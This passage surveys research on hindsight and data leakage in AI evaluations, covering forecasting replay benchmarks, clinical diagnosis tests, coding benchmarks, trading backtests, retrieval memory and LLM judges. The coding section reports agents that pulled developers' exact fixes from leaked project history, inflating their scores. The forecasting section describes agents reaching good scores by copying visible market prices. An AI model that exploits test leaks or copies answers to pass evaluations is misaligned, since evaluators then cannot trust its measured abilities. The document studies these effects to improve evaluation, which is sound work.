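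An agent searching a frozen corpus can find only what the builders saved. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticizes earlier replays for cutting agents off from the live web. FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, takes up to half of each list of search results from the live web, after the screening described earlier, and the rest from an archive of older pages.

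| Benchmark | Questions | As-of date | What agents can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future 2 | 1,417 | October 2025 | 16.2 million saved web pages |
| Bench to the Future 3 | 2,386 | Late April or May 2026 | Tens of thousands of saved web pages per question |
| Hindcast | 216 | The day before the market closed, but no later than January 31, 2026 | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments |
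| FutureSim | 330 | Moves forward daily to late March 2026 | 7.36 million news articles |
| WorldReasoner | 345 | Usually halfway between opening and resolution | 14,141 articles |
| FABench | 287 | July 1, 2026 | 20.1 million news pages, 684 Wikipedia articles and screened web search |

### What research adds to a forecast

Most of these benchmarks test the same model with and without documents. FABench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 50. The table shows FABench's results converted back to Brier scores.

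| Benchmark and model | Measure | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABench: GPT-6 Astra | Brier score | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| FABench: Kimi K3 | Brier score | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| FABench: Claude Opus 5.5 | Brier score | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| FABench: Qwen3.6-35B | Brier score | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Hindcast: Qwen3-32B | Brier score | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Hindcast: DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-7B | Brier score | 0.256 | 0.318 |
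| WorldReasoner: average of six models | Correct answers | 58.7% | 68.8% |

Documents improved the Brier score of all eight models in FABench and eight of the nine in Hindcast. The exception in Hindcast writes very long chains of reasoning, which may have left too little room for the documents. FABench's archive alone, without the web, produced about four fifths of the full gain. The archive's pages all predate July 1, so later information in the search results can't explain most of the improvement.

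Among FABench's eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from research. The gain had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of pages read, but only 0.24 with accuracy before any research. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without documents, but it opened less than one page per question on average, and three models overtook it when all of them could search.

Liptay and colleagues separated research from judgment more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.131 to 0.143 when the agents did their own research, but Gemini won by 0.141 to 0.153 when both received the same prepared summaries and couldn't search further. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information.

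The search service matters too. Tao and colleagues saved search results before the events and replayed them to several models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score just before the event ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the service, while the scores of four models using the same service ranged from 0.217 to 0.244. Most of the difference between services came from one, Serper. Scores with the other three were within 0.006 of one another.

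### When documents mislead

Documents sometimes made forecasts worse. In Hindcast, Ye and colleagues counted the answers from eight models that changed from wrong to right when the models were given documents, and subtracted those that changed from right to wrong. The result was +16 for sports, +12 for awards and +7 for trading and commodities, but −31 for entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, which few songs do. The models usually answered no without documents, but with them they mistook fans' excitement for evidence that the song would succeed.

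On 41 FABench questions, the models on average did worse than a 50% guess without documents and better with them. The reverse happened on 11 questions, and on another 76 the models did worse than a 50% guess either way. The corrections that Wang and colleagues traced came from decisive facts that were already public, such as a central bank's split vote. In one failure, several models relied on a launch date relayed on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, every published box-office forecast for a film was too high, so more reading couldn't help. On geopolitical questions, documents helped little or made forecasts worse on average, plausibly because so much of the coverage consisted of competing predictions.

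Agents' own notes can also mislead them. Goel and colleagues found that models in FutureSim sometimes treated their earlier notes as established facts. Tao and colleagues saw this before an interest rate decision by Norway's central bank. All four models kept notes stressing weak inflation and lowered their forecasts of a rate rise, while the market's estimate went up and the bank raised rates. Notes still helped overall. Without them, Gemini's average change between forecasts nearly doubled, from 0.045 to 0.084, and its forecasts moved in the market's direction only half the time.

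FutureSim's open-ended questions were harder. GPT-5.5 did best, and its first choice was right on 25% of them. The open-weight models, those with downloadable weights, had negative Brier skill scores in their standard setups, so they would have scored better by giving no answer. GPT-5.5 was often too confident. On 27% of the questions it got wrong, it gave its first choice a probability of at least 50%.

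### Grading the reasoning as well

A forecast can be right for bad reasons, and WorldReasoner is designed to detect this. After a question resolves, a language model collects the events that led to the outcome and links them in a graph of causes and effects. Some of the tested agents produce a similar graph as part of their forecast. Chi and colleagues then check how many of the five most important events in the first graph also appear in the agent's graph. An event counts if its description matches and its date is within seven days.

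Agents with search recovered only 9.8% of these events. Their forecasts were also no more accurate when they drew the graph (64.4%) than when they used search alone (68.8%).

The low recovery rate is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because the measure partly rewards guessing what happened next. The reference graph can include events from between the as-of date and the outcome, which an agent would have to predict almost to the week. An agent that correctly identified the main risk on the as-of date gets no credit if that risk never came about. The same agents recovered 14.4% when the as-of date was one day before resolution, by which time most of the events had happened. Human reviewers checked the events in the reference graphs, but the researchers describe the strength of the causal links as approximate.

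### The market price as a yardstick

On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 6 cents, which implies a probability of about 6%. Recording that price on the as-of date gives the evaluator a forecast that people made before the outcome was known. This forecast helps distinguish poor judgment from bad luck and a lack of information.

Two cases from Tao and colleagues show the difference between failing to use information and lacking it. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All four models read about the limits, but three failed to use this decisive fact and put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market price implied 6%. The other question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections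 of at most 46,000, but the market price implied a 99% chance, and the album sold 61,000. Traders seem to have had sales data that the search results lacked, so the forecasts in this case are poor evidence about the models' judgment.

The price also shows how hard a set of questions is. The best single agent in Bench to the Future 2 scored 0.131, while the best of the four models that Tao and colleagues compared scored 0.217. The higher score doesn't mean the second was a worse forecaster, because Tao and colleagues left out questions whose market prices already implied a nearly certain answer. The market itself scored 0.176 on the remaining questions.

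However, an agent that can see the price can get a good score by copying it. Suppose its forecast is the market's price plus some disagreement, d. If the disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, then:

Agent's average Brier score = market's average Brier score + average of d²

When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market, and its gap to the market fell from 0.028 to 0.010. Halving every disagreement cuts the penalty to a quarter, so moving halfway toward the price would by itself have reduced the gap to about 0.007. The improvement therefore doesn't require any better judgment about the events. For their main comparison, they hid search results that showed the price. Wang and colleagues blocked known prediction-market sites.

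The two studies reached different results. All the models that Tao and colleagues tested trailed the market, including the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In FABench, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index, and the best three were slightly above it. One point on the index equals a little under 0.01 in Brier score at this level. All eight models trailed the market when they had no documents.

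FABench's comparison covers only 54 questions, too few to show that any model is better than the market. Some of these questions have the logical leakage described earlier, which may favor the models over people who traded before July 1 without knowing which questions would be used. The two studies also differ in their models, subjects and time horizons. In the study by Tao and colleagues, more than half of the forecasts were about standard sports bets, on which the models nearly matched the market. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from other subjects, such as album sales and awards.

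### How closely replays match live results

A replay is faster than a live test and gives researchers more control. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes testing each change to its agent on the 1,907 questions then in the third edition. A full run takes hours and costs about $2,000, while a live tournament takes months and provides a few hundred questions.

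More questions also make small differences easier to detect. FutureSearch's agent led the best single-model agent in that comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about ±0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about ±0.007 with 300 questions. With 50, it would be about ±0.018, too large to detect this lead reliably.

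A replay is useful only if agents that do well in it also do well on live questions. Wildman and colleagues reported that their replay could produce results comparable to live-internet forecasts on questions that were still open. FutureSearch adds that the two methods ranked forecasters similarly. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a forecaster developed on the benchmark, but it also enters the forecaster in tournaments that other organizations score.

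FutureSearch's agent has had strong but uneven live results. FutureSearch lists it second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament. In eleven two-week contests between June and October, it came first three times but placed as low as 17th. It is 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench, a separate live benchmark. One agent doing well in both replays and live contests doesn't show that a replay would rank the others correctly. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit to a benchmark it uses repeatedly, and treats live tournaments as the final test.

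In a neighboring field, *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compares eight models that forecast series of numbers. Three fixed benchmarks all ranked Chronos-2 first, but in a live test it fell to the bottom and two other models rose to the top. The fixed and live benchmarks presumably also used different data, so timing may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that models can rank differently in live use even when several fixed tests agree.

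### Where AI forecasters stand in live tests

ForecastBench continually adds new questions. According to the research group Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others are generated from databases of figures such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

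Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputed the comparison, noting that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the models had kept improving. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model could match the market's accuracy while adding almost nothing of its own. The second objection doesn't apply to the questions made from databases, which have no market price to copy.

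Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season, so the bots aren't compared with old human scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places and an AI came third in the last Metaculus Cup before summer 2026. A bot called laertes won the summer 2026 Cup, according to the standings FutureSearch lists.

A contest of about fifty questions depends heavily on luck, so team averages are better evidence. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that. On live questions, where nobody could have leaked the outcome, the best bots are now about as good as professional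 forecasters.

### Why question sets expire

Live tournaments always need new questions. Replays do too, because each new generation of models may have learned the old answers in training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value for this reason.

The three editions of Bench to the Future show how quickly models' training cutoffs overtake a benchmark's questions. By April 2026, most leading models had training cutoffs later than the 299 questions in the 2025 edition. The second edition appeared that month with questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, already seemed to use information from after the questions' dates in its forecasts.

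The third edition's as-of dates begin in late April 2026, but Claude Opus 5's training data run into May, so FutureSearch checked the model for leakage. Claude Opus 5 answered none of five multiple-choice questions about major events in May correctly, and its lead over other models was no larger on questions close to its cutoff. FutureSearch found no sign that the model knew outcomes, but five questions is a small sample, and scores alone can't rule out leakage. The company also accepts that more recent training data may have helped the model search better. Some of the difference between Claude Opus 5's score of 0.120 and the 0.132 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, which has a cutoff four months earlier, may come from recency rather than skill.

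For each model, Chi and colleagues excluded questions that began before its cutoff. They had planned 720 combinations, with six models answering 120 questions each, but kept 525. Their percentages imply that 118 questions remained for GPT-4o, which has a cutoff in October 2023, and 55 for GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff in August 2025. Without documents, GPT-5.4 was right on 52.7% of those 55 but on 69.2% of the full 120, so it must have been right on about 83% of the 65 excluded questions. Some of those may have been easier, but including them would have made the model look much better at forecasting.

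Builders can renew a benchmark in two ways. FutureSearch saves pages while the questions are still open, so it has to plan each edition in advance. Wang and colleagues and Goel and colleagues use a news archive that another organization continuously collects, so they can build a test afterward for any date the archive covers. Hindcast can add new markets as they resolve, which Ye and colleagues argue will keep it from going out of date. But its Reddit archive ends on January 31, 2026, and unless someone extends it, agents will have to forecast further ahead from the same posts as time passes.

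Evaluators who update a benchmark with newer questions still have to wait for the events that answer them. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its current models, so their training data may include answers to the third edition of Bench to the Future, and FABench's questions begin just after that date. An evaluator testing one of these models on forecasts three months ahead would have had to wait until about October for the first answers. Scores on new questions can't be compared directly with scores on old ones, so evaluators also have to run older models on the new questions.

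## How do verdicts in medicine, coding and trading change when later information is removed?

People who build forecasting benchmarks expect later information to leak and design their tests to account for it. In medicine, programming and trading, later information has often entered tests through routine steps, such as summarizing a patient's record or copying a software project. Several studies have now run the same systems with and without this information to see how far scores fall and whether the same system still scores best.

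Scores can fall a long way without changing the ranking. Suppose one agent scores 60% and another 55%. If removing later information costs each of them 7 points, the first still leads by 5. If it costs the first agent 7 points and the second only 1, the second leads by 54% to 53%. The order changes when:

Leader's drop − rival's drop > leader's original lead

### Patient descriptions written after the diagnosis

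A diagnostic agent typically reads a short description of a patient, orders tests, sees the results and names a disease. Benchmark developers usually take the description from the hospital's discharge summary, which doctors write after reaching a diagnosis. If the agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator, usually another language model, makes up a result. The simulator often has the whole record, including the diagnosis.

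Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used a method called HINDAUDIT to measure how much each of these steps reveals. They started from 27,489 emergency admissions to one US medical center, in 50 common diagnostic categories. For the main comparison, they gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and asked for the most likely category. Random guesses would be right 2% of the time.

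| What the models read | Correct | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Record from arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The arrival record contains the main complaint, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, a pain score and the patient's earlier illnesses. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher with the summary than with this record, and about 20 points higher with the discharge history. Zhu and colleagues first noticed these gaps while exploring the data, so they fixed a rule in advance, repeated the test on 1,091 other patients and found gaps of 11 and 18 points. Turning the arrival record into a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so writing style explains little of the difference.

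Developers usually guard against leaks by rejecting summaries that name the diagnosis. All the summaries in this test had passed such a filter. Deleting the remaining diagnosis terms made every kind of summary harder to diagnose from by about the same amount, so the gaps between them didn't shrink. The strongest clues were often symptoms, which a list of disease names doesn't include.

Zhu and colleagues invented a case to illustrate this. The arrival record of a 68-year-old woman lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary of the same visit includes "two days of black, tarry stools" and daily ibuprofen. The summary doesn't mention internal bleeding, but most doctors would suspect it immediately.

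The same case shows why the measured gap is an upper bound on hindsight. A doctor at the bedside could have learned about the stools by asking, or the person who wrote the summary may have picked out that detail because they knew the diagnosis. The database has no emergency doctors' notes from the time, so researchers can't tell which happened. The 14 and 20 points therefore combine hindsight with information that a doctor could fairly have had. The bound is also approximate, because the earlier illnesses in the arrival record came from the discharge summary too and could contain some hindsight.

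The summary's effect on accuracy varied by disease. It raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 45 for abdominal hernia, conditions doctors usually confirm with a scan or procedure. It gave no advantage for headache or nausea, where the patient's complaint is practically the diagnosis. Each category had only 10 to 31 patients, so these figures are rough.

### Why the simulator mattered less

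Zhu and colleagues tested whether a simulator given a patient's diagnosis, such as kidney failure, produces laboratory results that point to that diagnosis. They trained a statistical model on real laboratory results and used it to predict the diagnosis from simulated ones. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's input raised the model's accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

The likely reason is that the simulators already had the discharge history. A simple text classifier could identify the right category from that history in 55.9% of cases, so stating the diagnosis added little. The simulated results were also less informative than real ones, even when the simulator was given the diagnosis.

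One possible exception was a group of 175 patients with conditions that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests. One agent was right about these patients 4 points more often when the simulator had their history and diagnosis than when it had only their sex and complaint. With the fuller record, the simulator more often replaced a patient's normal result with the abnormal one typical of the disease. Zhu and colleagues chose this group after the main tests, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the history. They tested only laboratory results, and a simulated scan report, which is free text, could reveal more.

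### Higher scores in nearly the same order

Six agents then worked through the 1,053 cases, ordering up to eight examinations each and receiving the real results. On average, they diagnosed 30.7% of patients correctly when they started from the arrival record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

Ordering tests reduced the benefit of the summary. For the four models in both experiments, the average benefit fell from 14.2 points to 7.5, presumably because the real results supplied some of the information hinted at in the summary.

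The agents ranked almost the same with the summary as with the arrival record. Only one of the 15 pairs changed order. Qwen2.5-32B led Phi-4 by 0.7 points with the summary and trailed it by 2.6 with the arrival record. The summary raised every agent's score by a similar amount, between 4.9 and 8.6 points, because they had all read the same revealing text. Their scores from the arrival record varied more, from 22.5% to 38.7%.

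A hospital that used the benchmark to choose among these six agents would probably have made the same choice if the later information had been removed. But it would have been wrong to expect the chosen agent to diagnose 45% of new patients on arrival. All six were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether the leading commercial models would gain as much from the later information.

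### Evidence that looks obvious afterward

Someone reviewing a missed diagnosis can read the whole record and see which facts would have settled the case. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured this advantage. The main experiment used 181 cases that DeepSeek-V3.2 could diagnose correctly from the full record.

In one condition, the model requested one piece of evidence at a time without knowing what it would show. In the other, it read every fact in the case except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful ones. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the case using only the selected facts.

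| Requests or selected facts | Evidence chosen in advance | Evidence chosen from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% correct | 55.8% correct |
| 3 | 33.1% correct | 73.5% correct |
| 12 | 52.5% correct | 77.3% correct |

Three requests yielded only 2.09 new facts on average, because some repeated a known fact or asked for something that wasn't in the record. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts in each case, choosing from the full record still produced the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases, so about 30 points of the 40-point difference remained.

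On 120 of the cases, the model was right 75.0% of the time with the full record. It was right 31.7% of the time when it instead chose three items from a menu of available evidence with the results hidden. Its accuracy was the same when it made requests in its own words, so badly worded requests don't explain the rest of the gap.

Withholding the diagnosis didn't remove hindsight, because a model that has seen every result can ignore the normal scans and pick the abnormal blood test. But a doctor choosing which test to order doesn't know which one will be abnormal. A reviewer who expected an agent to find the three best facts in three requests would be asking for something that no amount of skill could guarantee.

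Part of the gap is avoidable, though. Asking again for a known fact wastes a request whatever the results turn out to be. In a separate test on 200 cases, a better method of questioning raised accuracy by 14.5 points over a standard one. Ling describes the choice from the full record as a reference point, not a method anyone could use with a patient. The percentages also don't estimate accuracy in ordinary practice, because the model could solve every case when given complete information.

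### Coding tests that still contained the fix

To test a programming agent, researchers often restore a real software project to its state just before its developers fixed a bug. The agent writes its own fix, and the researchers run tests to see whether it works. But projects keep a record of every change, and in some widely used test copies, the files were old but the record still included later changes. An agent that searched the record could find the developers' fix.

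In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found this problem in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 such tasks. They made a cleaned version with the same files but no later history, and compared 17 models on both. The last column is calculated from the models' scores.

| Model | Public version | Cleaned version | Rank among the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
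| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 1st → 2nd |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | 2nd → 1st |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 3rd → 17th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 4th → 8th |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 5th → 3rd |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | 7th → 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 9th → 11th |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the change at the top could be chance, but Qwen3-Coder Next's fall from third to last is too large to be chance. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, close to the cleaned result. Qwen3-Coder Next scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on the public version, but 7 points lower once neither had access to the fix.

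The drops in the coding tests were uneven because agents had to look for the leaked information in the project's history, which some models did regularly and others rarely. In the hospital study, the revealing details were in the text that every agent read. Gupta and colleagues counted successful coding runs in which the agent had displayed the developers' exact fix. These made up 5.3% of tasks for GPT-5.4 and 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, but none for GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.2.

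This count doesn't show how much a score needs correcting. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3.3 points after cleaning, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without help. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.9 points, more than its count, which suggests it also found answers elsewhere, such as in later changes that contained the same code.

A few lines of instructions could make the leak much larger. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% on the public version and 49.7% on the cleaned one. When Gupta and colleagues told it to study the project's history before editing anything, its score on the public version rose to 66.8%. Part of that rise may be legitimate, since older history can help explain a bug and the cleaned run didn't include the instruction for comparison. But two teams testing the same model could reach very different conclusions just because one told it to study the history first,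 which is a common debugging habit.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same fault in another collection. The software that prepared its test copies had removed later history from Python projects but not from those in other languages. They ran eight models on 300 affected tasks before and after removing that history. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0, and no model scored higher afterward. These comparisons used one run each, so a 2-point drop, or six tasks, might be due to chance. Because Opus 4.7 dropped 6 points more than Qwen 3.6-flash, it would stay ahead only if it had led by more than 6 points before the removal.

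An agent that found a fix in the project's history was not necessarily cheating. Programmers routinely read that history to work out why something broke, and the people who built the tests had left the answer there. The high scores measure how well an agent finds an existing solution, but they are poor evidence of how well it would fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing models on SWE-Bench-Pro use cleaned scores or report how much the agents were exposed to the leak. Their cleaned comparison doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 79.5% on the public version, so it's unclear whether that score needs a large correction.

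### A new order among trading agents

In trading, the biggest change in ranking comes from Look-Ahead-Bench, the small test in which models trade five technology stocks. Its three commercial dated models are named Pitinf. The table shows by how many percentage points each model beat or trailed holding the shares over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024.

| Model | 2021 | 2024 | Rank among the six models |
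|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | 1st → 5th |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | 2nd → 2nd |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | 3rd → 6th |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | 4th → 1st |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | 5th → 3rd |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | 6th → 4th |

A simple rule that bought the stocks with the best recent returns gained 8.0 points in 2021 and 5.8 in 2024. Three models beat it in 2021, but only Pitinf-Large did in 2024. An investor who relied on the 2021 backtest would have chosen DeepSeek and done slightly worse in 2024 than by holding the shares.

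Benhenda argues that larger ordinary models suffer more because they memorize more. The evidence is weak, since the larger Llama model lost less than the smaller one. DeepSeek's result is also hard to interpret. Benhenda gives its cutoff as July 2024, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* puts it at December 2024 or January 2025. If the later dates are right, the second period wasn't entirely after DeepSeek's cutoff, and its poor result there must have a cause other than the cutoff.

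### How much of a trading ranking is luck?

Two studies from November 2026 used many more stocks and runs. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade shares in 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. He first showed that a backtest can leak later information even if every headline has the right date. If the backtest matches news to prices by date, an agent can use a headline published at 16:05 to trade at that day's 16:00 closing price.

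Wang tested the effect of later information on a trading rule that buys a company's shares after good news about its results and bets against them after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on data from 2026. When it traded only after publication, at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn 1.03% each when matched by date, but lost 0.08% with the correct timing.

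Wang's benchmark therefore shows headlines only after publication, and it runs each period with and without the companies' names. To check for leaks, software replaces all prices and news after a chosen day with random data, then rebuilds what the agent would have seen. If anything the agent would have seen before that day changes, later data must have reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught them all when the chosen days were days when the agent made decisions. When other days were chosen, it missed every one-day leak in 2026.

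The models had also memorized some past share movements. Without giving it any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It gave the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. Its ranking of the shares correlated with the actual ranking at 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

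In 91 runs, no agent earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to certain types of stock could explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model could easily change if the runs were repeated. Look-Ahead-Bench covered different periods and used different rules, but its much smaller set of stocks gives no reason to expect more stable results.

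Even the list of stocks can contain hindsight. Wang chose companies that are large today, and holding all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 17.2%. An agent that picked at random from this list would have looked skilled compared with the index. Wang therefore also compares each decision with a random stock from the same industry on the same day. On that measure, the average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill.

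### Trading before the news

Agents might still profit from events whose dates are known in advance. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), agents decided whether to buy or bet against a company's shares shortly before it announced its results. The test covered 598 announcements and five models.

GPT-5.6 Luna, given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, correctly predicted the direction of the shares for 59.2% of announcements before its knowledge cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent that ran on Google's Gemini and was given the companies' names earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% afterward. Without the names, it did not make such a large gain.

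Memory may not explain the entire fall. Buying before every announcement earned 0.18% on average, and almost all of that came from 2020, when every model could have known the outcomes. An agent that mostly bought would have done better in 2020 even without remembering anything. Wang therefore compares agents with simple strategies as well as with their own earlier results. No agent reliably beat those strategies.

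A second test, of 409 share price falls of at least 3% on bad news, produced a similar result. The Gemini agent judged nearly every fall excessive and bought the shares 96% of the time. Buying after every fall beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 trading days, and no agent did better by choosing which falls to buy after. The Gemini agent's record mainly reflects buying almost every time, though it might look like an expert at spotting overreactions if readers saw only its winning trades.

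Training can also affect how much a model memorizes. When Li and colleagues altered the facts of past market events, InvestLM, a model fine-tuned on financial data, kept about 88% of its predictions, compared with 69% to 82% for the trading systems described earlier. A specialist model could therefore score highest in a backtest partly because it has memorized more of the outcomes.

Some agents collect their own data and write their own backtests, so they can leak later information into the test themselves. *FinCosmos* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses programs to check the data and backtest an agent delivers, and fails any run that uses information from the future. Such a leak is fair evidence that the agent did its job badly, because keeping later data out is part of that job, whereas the leak in the coding tests was the test builders' mistake.

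### What an agent's memory owes to later events

An agent that learns from earlier work creates another problem for backtests. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a search system would have answered a request in March. The evaluator restores the documents as they were in March but leaves the system with its memory of every request through December. The system then has nine months of experience that it couldn't have had in March.

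Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, measured this effect in systems that search for the tables and texts needed to answer a request. They kept the documents, the request and the amount of memory the system could consult the same, and changed only whether that memory could include later requests:

Hindsight gain = score with later memory − score with past memory only

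The score was the share of relevant items among the first 100 results. Later memory raised it by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points across 12 combinations of subject, search method and request order. The researchers arranged the request order in those tests. With technical questions in their real order, the gain was 2.72 points.

Including later requests in the memory also distorted the measured effect of having a memory. The first kind tested stored the results of earlier searches and moved those items up the list for similar requests. With only past requests in memory, the system scored 6.57 to 14.37 points lower than with no memory. Including later requests hid between about a third and a half of that harm. For example, if a system scored 70% without memory, 60% with past requests in memory and 64% with later requests included, the hindsight gain would be 4 points and would hide 40% of the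 10-point harm.

The second kind of memory simulated users who always clicked on the relevant items. It improved results by 4.65 to 18.96 points using past requests alone, and later requests added another 4.11 to 9.58 points. Real users click less reliably, so these figures are probably too high, but they show that hindsight can also exaggerate the benefit of a component that works.

Zhou and colleagues warn that such errors could lead a developer to keep the wrong component. In their tests, the basic verdict never reversed, because the harmful memory looked harmful even with hindsight and the useful one looked useful without it. The verdict would reverse only if the true effect were smaller. For example, if a memory lowered a system's score by 3 points and hindsight raised it by 5, the memory would appear to improve the score by 2.

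The gain also depends on how early in the log the tested request comes. It averaged 7.26 points for requests a fifth of the way through and 1.43 points for requests four fifths of the way through, when fewer later requests remained. Two equally good systems could therefore get different scores if an evaluator tested one on early requests and the other on late ones. To avoid this, the evaluator can date every entry in the memory and, for each request, rebuild the memory from earlier entries only.

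## Can a grader who knows the outcome judge the decision fairly?

A grader may see later information that the evaluator withheld from the agent. For example, a diagnostic agent may see only a patient's arrival record, while the reviewer has read the discharge summary. Outcome bias and hindsight bias can then distort the grade. Evaluators now often use language models as graders, known as LLM judges, and some agents review their own past runs. A model's verdict can also depend on the outcome, but an evaluator can run the same model again without showing it the outcome.

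### Do AI graders show hindsight bias?

Older models showed strong hindsight bias. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In the experiment on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility, the effect was much larger in the models than in people, as Nakayashiki (2026) notes in *Lessons from Luck*. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) reported that models' clinical judgments also shifted, in a way consistent with hindsight bias, when the models could see a patient's complete timeline.

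Some newer models make a small error in the opposite direction. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible results. An item of this kind might say that a man lost his balance on a ladder and ask how likely he was to fall off. In one session, a model estimated the chance without knowing the result. In another, it learned the result but had to set it aside and estimate the chance "from the situation alone". The measure was:

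Hindsight shift = estimate after learning the result − estimate without it

The average shift was negative for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang tested at two levels of reasoning. Hindsight bias would have made it positive. The statistical lower bound on the drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the instruction to ignore the result, the estimates were 3.9 points higher for Claude and 0.9 points higher for Gemini at its higher reasoning level, so the instruction had an effect, but the models may have overcorrected. Jhang doesn't identify the cause. The descriptions come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

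The experiment also tested whether a model judges better when it gives five weighted estimates instead of one. For Gemini at its higher level, this raised the hindsight shift by 4.5 points. Some of that rise undid the overcorrection, so it's unclear whether the change helped or hurt. In a simpler test, each model learned that something had happened and then estimated how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Giving five estimates moved GPT-OSS-120B's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude's 4.2 points closer. An evaluator would need to test this method on a particular model before relying on it.

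These experiments tested for hindsight bias, not outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a weakness of LLM judges that is closer to outcome bias, called fallacy oversight. A judge with this weakness ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

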